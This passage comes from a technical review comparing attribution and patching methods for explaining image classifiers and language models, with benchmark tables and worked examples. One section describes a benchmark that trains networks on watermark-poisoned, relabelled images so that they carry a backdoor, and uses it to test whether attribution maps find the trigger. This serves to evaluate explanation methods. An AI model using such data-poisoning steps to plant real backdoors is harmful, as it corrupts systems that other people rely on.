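Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely while the lower layers keep their trained weights. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should be blank in both maps. When Binder and colleagues randomized the upper part of VGG-16, the LRP maps left the lake and the grass blank both before and after randomization, and the outline of a fish stayed marked.

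In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomizing a layer may not change the output much. Binder and colleagues randomized individual layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should then also stay much the same.

This makes it doubtful that an explanation method is better if its maps change faster as the network's weights are randomized. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified LRP and gradient × input to make them more sensitive to random weights. Ordinary LRP still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks were randomized, and the modified version removed much of it. But if the lower layers still responded mainly to the bird, the ordinary map may have been more accurate.

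When the lower layers are still trained, some similarity to the original picture is not a fault in the method. But that reasoning doesn't explain why guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture after every layer was randomized.

### The same test on other tasks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between the maps of trained and random networks to the choice of task. In an image of a digit, the digit is the only object, so both networks may respond to it, and similar maps could be correct for both. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's map.

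In one experiment, researchers added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digit images. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each marked the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another experiment, the researchers placed two small photographs side by side and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. When the pair was an espresso and a baboon, both methods marked mainly the espresso, while their maps for a random network covered both photographs.

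These examples show that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on training, but they don't answer the earlier objection that the maps hardly depend on which class is being explained. A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out in its early layers, and a guided map would then leave them out whichever class is being explained.

Yona and Greenfeld propose averaging the change in the map over the tasks that an image could belong to:

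sum over tasks t of [ map from the network trained on t − map from a random network ] × probability of t given the image.

This makes the test easier to pass. A method whose map never changes on the ordinary task still passes if the map changes on an artificial one, so passing gives little assurance that the method can explain the ordinary network. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suspect that the test, when done carefully, is too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

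### Perturbation methods and fixed thresholds

Perturbation methods should pass the weight-randomization test almost automatically. Occlusion, for example, depends only on the network's outputs, so its map must change if random weights change how the output responds to each patch. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every method in its comparison passed when all the weights of a small network trained on synthetic images were randomized.

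Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, extended the single-layer version to LIME and DeepLIFT and to five network architectures. They also replaced judgement by eye with a threshold, counting a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. The threshold comes from a study of how people rate picture similarity.

LIME could meet the 0.01 threshold through sampling noise alone, because it draws random samples and two runs on the same network might differ by more than that. Repeating the explanation without changing any weights would show how much of the difference is noise.

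The rule for a whole dataset is also lenient, because it requires 1 − SSIM, averaged over layers and images, to reach only 0.01. In a 20-layer network, a method passes even if randomizing 19 of the layers leaves the map unchanged, as long as randomizing the other one lowers the SSIM to 0.8, because the average is then 0.2/20 = 0.01.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Random weights can expose a map that ignores the network, but they don't provide a correct map to compare it with. Many researchers have tried to obtain one by training networks on synthetic images where they know which objects determine the label. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network can predict the labels without using all of those objects. The labels in its images depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge, but a network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at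 the edge. A correct map of this network would have looked wrong to anyone who assumed that it used both.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network determines which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It starts by recognizing whole numbers from 0 to 255, the possible values of a colour channel:

I>i(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

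IN(x) = ReLU( I>N−1(x) − I>N(x) )

The first expression is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The second is therefore 1 only if x equals N. To recognize the number 5, for instance, the network computes 1 − 0 = 1 for a value of 5, and 1 − 1 = 0 for a value of 7. It recognizes a colour when all three channels match:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU( IR(r) + IG(g) + IB(b) − 2 ).

Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and the network predicts the colour with the largest count. Every pixel of a target colour therefore matters equally, and the background has no effect. Pixels of the other target colours lower the class probability, so the correct signs of the attributions for that probability are known too.

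To score a map, Zhang and colleagues scale it to between −1 and 1 and compute versions of precision and recall. Precision is the share of attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the average strength of attribution on those pixels. They combine the two into an F1 score, which must be at least 0.5 for the map to pass. A map that marks only relevant pixels can therefore still fail if its attributions are uneven. For example, suppose four pixels matter and a map gives them 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and every other pixel 0. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 1.3/4 = 0.325, so its F1 score is 0.49 and it fails.

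| Method | Family | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-SHAP | Saliency | Passes if signs are ignored, fails for positive or negative scores alone |
| Integrated gradients | Saliency | Passes only with the background colour as the baseline |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | Passes only with the background colour as the replacement |
| LIME | Perturbation | Passes or fails depending on how the image is divided |
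| Extremal Perturbations | Perturbation | Passes for positive scores, but also marks irrelevant pixels |
| IBA, which masks activations | Perturbation at an internal layer | Passes for positive scores |
| Grad-CAM | Activation | Passes for positive scores, with blurred edges |

The last three methods produce smooth, positive maps, so Zhang and colleagues compared them with a smoothed version of the correct answer and ignored negative contributions. This is a reasonable way to check whether each method does what its designers intended, but we can't use the table to rank the families.

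Within a family of methods, the settings had a large effect on the results. LIME failed when its regions came from one standard segmentation algorithm, passed with another, and did better still with SAM, a large segmentation network. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with a black baseline even though the background was nearly black (20 in every channel). Choosing a baseline for an ordinary photograph is harder because nobody knows which colour the network treats as absent.

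Zhang and colleagues also made a version of the network that behaves unpredictably when it meets an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network might. This allowed them to check the removal scores against the truth. They ranked attribution methods by each score and by how well they matched the correct map, then computed the rank correlation:

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
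| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts to unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, measures how well the sum of several features' attributions predicts the effect of removing those features together. All three scores did worse when unfamiliar colours affected the output. Insertion's ranking of the methods was then almost unrelated to the correct one, which supports Picard and colleagues' concern that insertion relies too heavily on unfamiliar images. But insertion and deletion also ranked the methods imperfectly on the network that ignores such colours, so unfamiliar inputs aren't their only problem.

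### How far hand-built results carry over

Zhang and colleagues use their network only to reject claims that a method works for every network of a certain type. One clear failure refutes such a claim, but a pass proves little about other networks. Their network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, similar in size to a small trained classifier, but it may not behave like one.

The hand-built network stops counting a pixel if one of its colour channels changes by a single step out of 255. This particularly disadvantages integrated gradients. If a channel rises from 20 to 255 along the path, the colour detector can be nonzero only in the last 1/235 of the path. A trained classifier often recognises a darkened photograph much earlier on the path. A method's exact score on the hand-built network is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on photographs.

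The sensitivity to settings is more likely to carry over. Zhang and colleagues show photographs where changing the baseline makes integrated gradients and occlusion highlight different objects on a trained VGG16, and the flood study found similar reversals. Their tests don't cover transformers or text.

Synthetic images can also help with trained networks because their designers can remove an object without leaving a hole. The FunnyBirds benchmark does this with artificial birds, removing whole parts instead of pixels. Whole parts are also a fairer unit for comparing a coarse heatmap with a fine one. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses FunnyBirds together with removal scores on ordinary photographs. The network still has to learn from the birds, though, and may not use every part, so the experimenters must measure which parts it uses.

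### Cues planted by training

A test with a planted cue falls between testing a hand-built network and testing an ordinary one. Training sets the weights, as in an ordinary network, but the experimenters know one cue in the data that is very useful for the task.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) plant the cue as an attacker would, by adding a faint watermark to some training images and changing the labels of those images to one target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but chooses the target class when the watermark appears. On a watermarked image, an attribution for the target class should therefore highlight the watermark.

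To test a map, they replace its highest-ranked pixels in the watermarked image with the corresponding pixels from the clean original. If the map highlights the watermark, the network should return to the correct label. This avoids much of the trouble with replacement values, because the new pixels come from a real version of the same image. They also measure the share of the watermark's pixels that the map ranks near the top.

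The two measures can disagree if the network learned only part of the cue. Suppose a watermark covers 100 pixels and the network responds to only 50 of them. A map that marks exactly those 50 restores the correct label but finds only half of the watermark. The low second score would be an error in the benchmark, which assumes that the network uses the whole watermark. Zhang and colleagues' network could similarly ignore the objects in the centre.

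Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. This report classes most of them as saliency methods. The activation methods were mainly Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which adds gradients of the network's biases. The saliency methods generally found the watermark better than the activation methods did. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM did best on CIFAR-10, while integrated gradients and its relatives did best on traffic signs and were more consistent across the datasets.

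Grad-CAM did well on the four-photograph grids, where it only had to find the right quarter of the image. Its coarse cells are a much greater handicap when the target is a small pattern. The activation methods were more competitive when the triggers were faint and differed from image to image.

Guided Grad-CAM improved on Grad-CAM on all three datasets, even though it had failed the test with random weights. These results are compatible because the fine detail from guided backpropagation can help locate a watermark even if it also appears in maps of untrained networks. The method may therefore be useful for finding a small trigger, but not every sharp outline in the map is evidence of what the network learned.

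Yang and colleagues left perturbation methods out of the benchmark because of the computation they require and doubts about their reliability, so we don't know how these methods would have performed. Occlusion might easily find a compact watermark, but it could miss one if either half alone is enough to trigger the target class. The benchmark also excludes LRP and DeepLIFT because they violate formal requirements.

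Before ranking the methods, Yang and colleagues used the benchmark to choose settings for each group. Gradient methods did better with absolute values. Activation methods did better when they explained probabilities, while methods related to integrated gradients did better with logits. Using each group's better setting makes the comparison fairer, but the final scores may be slightly too high because the settings were chosen on the same benchmark.

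Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to find with attribution maps. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a network learns an obvious cue so easily that its weights need little fine adjustment. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that an attribution map will reveal a shortcut just because the shortcut is easy to see in the image.

### Can people predict the network?

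A map can mark the right pixels and still mislead a user about what the network does. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured this by asking people to predict a classifier's decisions. They recruited 1,150 participants online, and 723 passed the screening for the three experiments.

Each participant saw five images with the network's decisions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its decisions for seven new images without maps, so a map could help only by teaching them something that applied to other images. Every participant did this three times and saw only one type of explanation. One group received no maps, and a control group received maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the network.

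The experiments used three pairs of classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Two families of leaves.** Participants who weren't botanists could not tell them apart by shape.
- **Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet.** The network often confused them, and participants had to predict its mistakes as well as its correct answers.

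In the husky and fox experiments, half of the network's decisions were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by naming the animal correctly. The utility score is the accuracy of participants with maps divided by the accuracy of participants without them, combined over the three rounds. A score above 1 means the maps helped. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Explanation | Family | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
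|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | None | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | Saliency | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | Saliency | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | Saliency | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | Activation | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for detecting reliance on the background. By the last round, participants who had seen its maps predicted 84.1 per cent of the decisions correctly, compared with 62.9 per cent without maps. Snow and grass fill large areas, so a coarse map is enough to reveal them. The informative details on leaves, such as veins and edges, are small, which may be why three of the four saliency methods scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM on leaves.

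The methods' results on leaves are too close to rank the methods. Each group had about 30 people, who gave 21 answers each. A utility of 1.13 instead of 1.10 corresponds to about two percentage points of accuracy, and chance alone could produce a gap that small.

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think that the maps showed people where to look but not what to look for. A map that marks a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network uses their shape, size or colour. In support, they found that utility was lower when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

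This explanation is plausible, but the three experiments differ in other ways too. The fox network misclassified half of the selected images, and it may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. An experiment that varied only the visual similarity of the classes would test the explanation better.

### Useful maps and accurate maps

Colin and colleagues also compared utility with deletion scores. The relationship was weak and possibly inverse, and some of the methods that scored best on deletion were among the least useful to participants. They warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

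That warning assumes that the deletion score measures faithfulness well. But deletion tends to reward scattered pixels, which are also hard for people to interpret, so a method could score well on deletion and poorly with people without being especially faithful. The comparison is therefore better evidence against using deletion scores to predict usefulness than against making explanations more accurate.

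They also tested whether simpler maps were more useful, measuring complexity by how well an image file of the map compressed. Simpler maps tended to have higher utility in the husky experiment, but the results for leaves were inconclusive, and complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also concludes that attribution maps can reveal biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. He was one of the two lead researchers on the earlier study, so this isn't independent confirmation. He then develops methods that identify the visual concepts a network uses and estimate how important each one is. Elisha and colleagues take a similar approach in ConEx, which divides an attribution map among named concepts such as "yellow beak".

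The husky result shows that people can discover a shortcut nobody has described to them, but the conditions were favourable. There were only two classes, the network used the shortcut consistently, and participants could recognise snow and grass as soon as a map marked them. If a network instead relied on a faint tint across the whole photograph, an accurate map might mark every part of the image equally, leaving users no particular place to look.

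## The three families inside language models

The explanations compared so far mostly scored pixels or words. Researchers who study language models often want to score the parts inside the model, and each family has methods for this. A transformer keeps a running list of activations for every token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, a small fully connected network (the MLP) processes each token separately, and both add their results to the stream. Researchers can score a head, an MLP output or a point in the stream.

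| Family | For an image | For an internal unit |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion | Ablation, steering, activation patching |
| Saliency | Gradient × input, LRP | Attribution patching, relevance patching |
| Activation | Class activation maps | Probes, sparse autoencoder features |

Ablation sets an activation to zero or to an average value. Steering adds a vector to the activation, often along the direction of a probe or an autoencoder feature. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value it had when the model read a different text. The replacement is therefore a value the model produced, whereas a grey square placed over part of a photograph is an artificial replacement.

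### One patching run, step by step

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to fill the blank in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning" with "able" or "unable". Replacing "yet" with "so" reverses the right answer. One measurement takes three runs (the numbers here are illustrative):

1. **Base run.** The model reads the sentence with "so". The logit of "able" minus the logit of "unable" is 4.
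2. **Source run.** The model reads the sentence with "yet", and the experimenter saves its activations. The logit difference is −2.
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the "so" sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved value. The later layers then compute as usual, and the logit difference is 1.

The effect is the share of the gap between the two ordinary runs that the patch closes:

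(patched − base) / (source − base) = (1 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.5.

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the source run's answer. The two sentences need the same number of words so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

In Llama, patching the attention output at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early to middle layers, while patching it at the last token changed the answer in somewhat later layers. This suggests that the model first processes the conjunction at its own position and later moves the result to the last token, where it predicts the next word. Patching the MLP outputs made little difference.

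Bhattacharyya and Wein also used SHAP, probes and attribution patching on these models, but as stages of one investigation. For example, they used the words' SHAP scores to help decide which token positions to patch. The study shows how the families can be combined, but does not test whether their results agree.

### From a patched run to a gradient

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so patching every head separately takes 1,024 extra runs for each pair of sentences. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all 1,024 patches from one ordinary run on each sentence and one backward pass.

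Let a be a unit's activation in the base run, a + δ its activation in the source run, and M the output score as a function of that activation, with the rest of the base run left to respond normally. Patching measures

effect = M(a + δ) − M(a).

If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms,

where g is the gradient of M at a and H is its matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the activation difference times the gradient. Apart from the sign, this is gradient × (input − baseline), with the source run as the baseline.

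The estimate is exact if M is linear between the two activations. If M is flat at the base run's activation and changes only further toward the other one, the estimate misses the effect, as the gradient did in the three-input network at (0.8, 0.8, 1).

### Relevance patching on eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP coefficients. They tested how well both methods reproduce the effects measured by activation patching. The test used 100 pairs of prompts like "Ben gave a book to", with the two names swapped in the source run. The table shows each method's correlation with activation patching, with attribution patching first.

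| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
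| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

Relevance patching does better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods are accurate. The improvement is largest for the residual stream and the MLP outputs.

For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, only two changes to the backward pass produce this improvement. One holds the standard deviation in the normalization layers constant, and the other uses the ratio of output to input in the activation functions. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not hold the attention weights constant in these tests, so relevance patching could still measure a token's effect on those weights.

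A small example shows why the first change helps. Suppose a simplified normalization layer divides two activations by the length of their vector, and the output is the first normalized value. The base run has (1, 0) and the source run has (0, 1), so patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 0), because stretching the vector doesn't change the output and a tiny sideways step hardly changes it, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Holding the length fixed at 1 makes the gradient (1, 0). Its dot product with the activation difference, (−1, 1), is −1, which exactly matches the effect of patching here because both vectors have the same length.

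The results are much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where even relevance patching accounts for less than 40 per cent of the variation in measured effects. Since the other seven models are much smaller, the table gives little assurance about models of the size that companies deploy. The high correlations also call for some caution, because a few very strong effects can dominate Pearson's correlation, as the word "great" did in the film review example.

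### How large are the errors, and where do they come from?

Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates can correlate perfectly with the measured effects and still be half their size. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors directly. They averaged the error over the five attention heads with the largest measured effects, then divided it by the range of measured effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, attribution patching had errors between 7 and 69 per cent.

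A correction to attribution patching adds the second term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. Computing the Hessian H would take far too much computation, but differentiating g · δ gives the product Hδ directly. The correction takes about three times as long as attribution patching. If the source activation is far away, a multi-step version divides the distance into K parts and applies the correction at the start of each.

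For M(a) = a³, with a base activation of 1 and a source activation of 2, the true effect is 8 − 1 = 7. Attribution patching gives 3, the second-order correction gives 6, and applying that correction in two half-steps gives 6.75. Doubling the number of steps divides the remaining error by four.

The table shows the errors, in per cent, for some combinations. The last column uses integrated gradients along the path of a single head, with ten steps. Zhang and Wang did not run this method on Llama because they estimated each task would take 25 days on one graphics processor.

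| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

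On the name task, the multi-step correction removes most of the error for GPT-2 and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error, because the source activations are too far away for one expansion.

The results on the factual tasks are harder to interpret. With enough steps, integrated gradients along one head's path equals the patching effect, so its error should approach zero. Yet the error stays at 41 per cent on Gemma and 64 per cent on Pythia, almost the same as the error of the multi-step correction. More steps did not help on Pythia's name task either, where the error was 17.3 per cent with ten steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. The curvature that these methods can follow therefore explains only part of the error. The output may change very abruptly along the path, or the estimates and the reference may differ in some other way.

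Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. The network's response to a neuron was 2 to 66 times as curved as the neuron's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent. An earlier fix that accounts only for the patched unit therefore omits most of the curvature.

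The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the type of unit. In a wider test on Pythia-410M, its median error was 4 per cent for attention heads, 35 per cent for neurons before their activation function and 45 per cent for the residual stream. The correction lowered these to 1, 12 and 14 per cent. Attribution patching was also most accurate for attention outputs in most of the models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested.

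Even a good overall ranking can miss an important head. On GPT-2's name task, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects. It missed a known head in layer 4 that detects repeated words. That head ranked 7th by measurement but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates would not have patched it. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

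A user can flag likely errors of this kind by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that bad. The ratio is useful for choosing which heads to patch, since an unnecessary check only takes computing time.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses a small number of patched runs to correct the other estimates. In a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error, and a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more prompts does not remove an error that keeps the same sign, but a researcher can measure the error on a few prompts and subtract it from the estimates for the rest. On a factual task, this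 reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

For a single prompt, the procedure patches a sample of components and shifts the estimates for all the others by the median error in the sample. If the sampled effects exceed their estimates by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, every other estimate goes up by 0.2. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. The improvement is modest because one shift cannot correct the few very large errors, and the components with those errors still need to be patched individually.

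### One method, two robot models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They used original and altered instructions for the source and base runs. To alter an instruction, they replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left", named an absent object or deleted the text. They patched the layers that generate the movement and measured how well the result matched a recorded demonstration.

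| Model | Pearson's correlation | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 differs significantly from zero. In the most serious failures, attribution patching got the sign of the effect wrong. It estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013 in four layers where the measured effects were clearly negative, at about −0.05 to −0.35. Someone relying on the estimates would have concluded that these layers hardly mattered.

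Reversed directions do not explain the whole discrepancy. Without them, Spearman's correlation rose to 0.251, but Pearson's rose only from 0.089 to 0.097, and neither was significant. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output, which would fit the particularly large errors in early layers. But GR00T N1.7 also has many layers, so depth alone can't explain the discrepancy.

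The two models differ in how they receive the instruction. GR00T N1.7 has separate attention layers for reading the output of its language and vision model, whereas π0.5 shares attention with that model throughout. Two models are too few to attribute the difference in results to this design. In practice, a user can patch a sample of layers and check how well the results correlate with the estimates before relying on the estimates for the other layers.

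### Scoring whole circuits

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough for a task. A common measure of success removes everything else and checks how much of the model's performance remains:

circuit faithfulness = (score with the circuit only − score with everything removed) / (score of the full model − score with everything removed).

Removing a part usually means replacing its activations with their average values. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit alone, and 0 for the model with every part removed, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75.

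Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a good circuit. In the three-input network, patching x1 or x2 alone has no effect, so a circuit chosen from perfectly accurate single-component scores would leave both out. EAP-IG avoids this. As described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it averages the gradient over several points on the line between the two inputs being compared, then multiplies the average by the activation difference. Because it moves all the components together, it gives x1 and x2 half the credit each, as integrated gradients did earlier. This makes it a poor estimate of a single patch's effect but possibly a better guide to which components a circuit needs.

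The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, compares methods on two tasks. The first is finding circuits, where attribution patching and its relatives did best, together with methods that optimize a mask over the network's connections. The second is locating a particular variable, such as an intermediate result, in the activations. A supervised method did best there, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. In a shared task based on the benchmark later that year, teams improved the circuit scores, partly by combining several methods.

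Zhang and Wang report that their second-order correction also improves circuit faithfulness on the benchmark. Their results for GIM, a competing method, show how much the target matters. GIM changes the backward pass through the attention weights to find better circuits, but in Zhang and Wang's tests of single heads, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They accept that these results are not evidence against GIM as a way of finding circuits.

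Circuits of autoencoder features can depend on information the autoencoders fail to capture. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built circuits for choosing between singular and plural verbs in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But the feature circuits also included extra parts for whatever the autoencoders had failed to reconstruct. When the researchers removed these parts from the residual stream, performance collapsed, so the readable features alone were not enough to do the task. Relevance patching found circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, using a single backward pass.

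### Three families on the same layer

Few studies compare all three families on one layer of a language model, and not all of them include measured effects. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to the last layer of a ModernBERT model they had trained to recognize Alzheimer's disease from clinical data. The methods included ablation, integrated gradients and the activations themselves, with and without a sparse autoencoder.

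The explanations were scored for stability and sparseness. Moving from ordinary activations to autoencoder features left the stability of gradient × activation almost unchanged on the two-class task. The scores improved much more when another network, trained partly for stability, produced the explanations. Stability is useful in a clinic, but a high stability score doesn't show that an explanation is informative about the patient, since an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable.

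Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with measured effects in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. They took sentences from film reviews and read the features at each sentence's last token.

They trained two probes to predict from these features whether a review was positive. One was linear, and the other was a small network that used 116 of the features. The researchers explained the probes' outputs with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. For comparison, they also ranked the features by the probes' weights.

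To measure effects, they changed one feature at a time in GPT-2 itself. Ablation set the feature to zero, and steering increased it by an amount scaled to its usual size. The effect was the change in the logit difference, "wonderful" minus "awful". Replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes the output even without an edit, so they compared each result with a run that used the unedited reconstruction.

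For the linear probe, the three attribution methods gave identical scores, as they must for a linear model with the same baseline. For the small network, the rank correlations between methods were:

| Methods | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and gradient × input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP | 0.62 |
| SHAP and gradient × input | 0.42 |
| Probe weights and any of the three | 0.00 to 0.04 |

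Their links with the measured effects of steering were weaker. In the next table, "size" means the scores and effects were compared without their signs, and "direction" means the signs were included. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Attribution | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × input | 0.26* | −0.05 |
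| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Small network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Small network | Probe weights | −0.01 | No sign |

The three methods that agreed with one another were weak predictors of the size of the effects and did not predict their direction. The linear probe's weights predicted direction best. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention.

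That conclusion is sound, but these results are weaker evidence that the attributions were wrong, because the attributions explain a probe and the effects are on GPT-2's own prediction. The probe can use a feature that GPT-2's later layers don't use, like x3 in the three-input network, so an attribution could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this test. Attribution patching on the "wonderful" and "awful" logits would have allowed a more direct comparison.

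The poor results on direction also have a likely cause in the averaging. For the linear probe, a feature's score is

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the baseline sentences).

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly due to chance. If a feature averages 1.0 in the test sentences and 1.1 in the 100 baseline sentences, a positive weight produces a negative score. Another random baseline could reverse the sign. The probe weights don't have this problem, which may be why they did better.

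Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging. Across all features, they also predicted the size of effects much better, with a correlation of 0.41 for the linear probe, compared with −0.27 for the averaged scores. But many features with high average scores are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed considered only active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear probe and reversed for the small network. The single-sentence scores still predicted the direction of effects better, though their correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09.

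In a final test, the researchers made known changes to sentences, either deleting the only emotional word or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful". They checked whether the methods gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen features. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | SHAP, single sentence | Averaged attributions | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
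| Word inserted | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Word deleted | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The methods detected insertions but not deletions, even though GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction in 77 per cent of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed think that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position may also matter, because the added clause was always at the end of the sentence, next to the token where they read the features, while a deleted word could have been anywhere.

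The study covers one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. In ten random samples of 20 features, instead of all 116, none of the correlations remained significant after correction. Modest true effects could have gone undetected.

### Why patching is not a perfect reference

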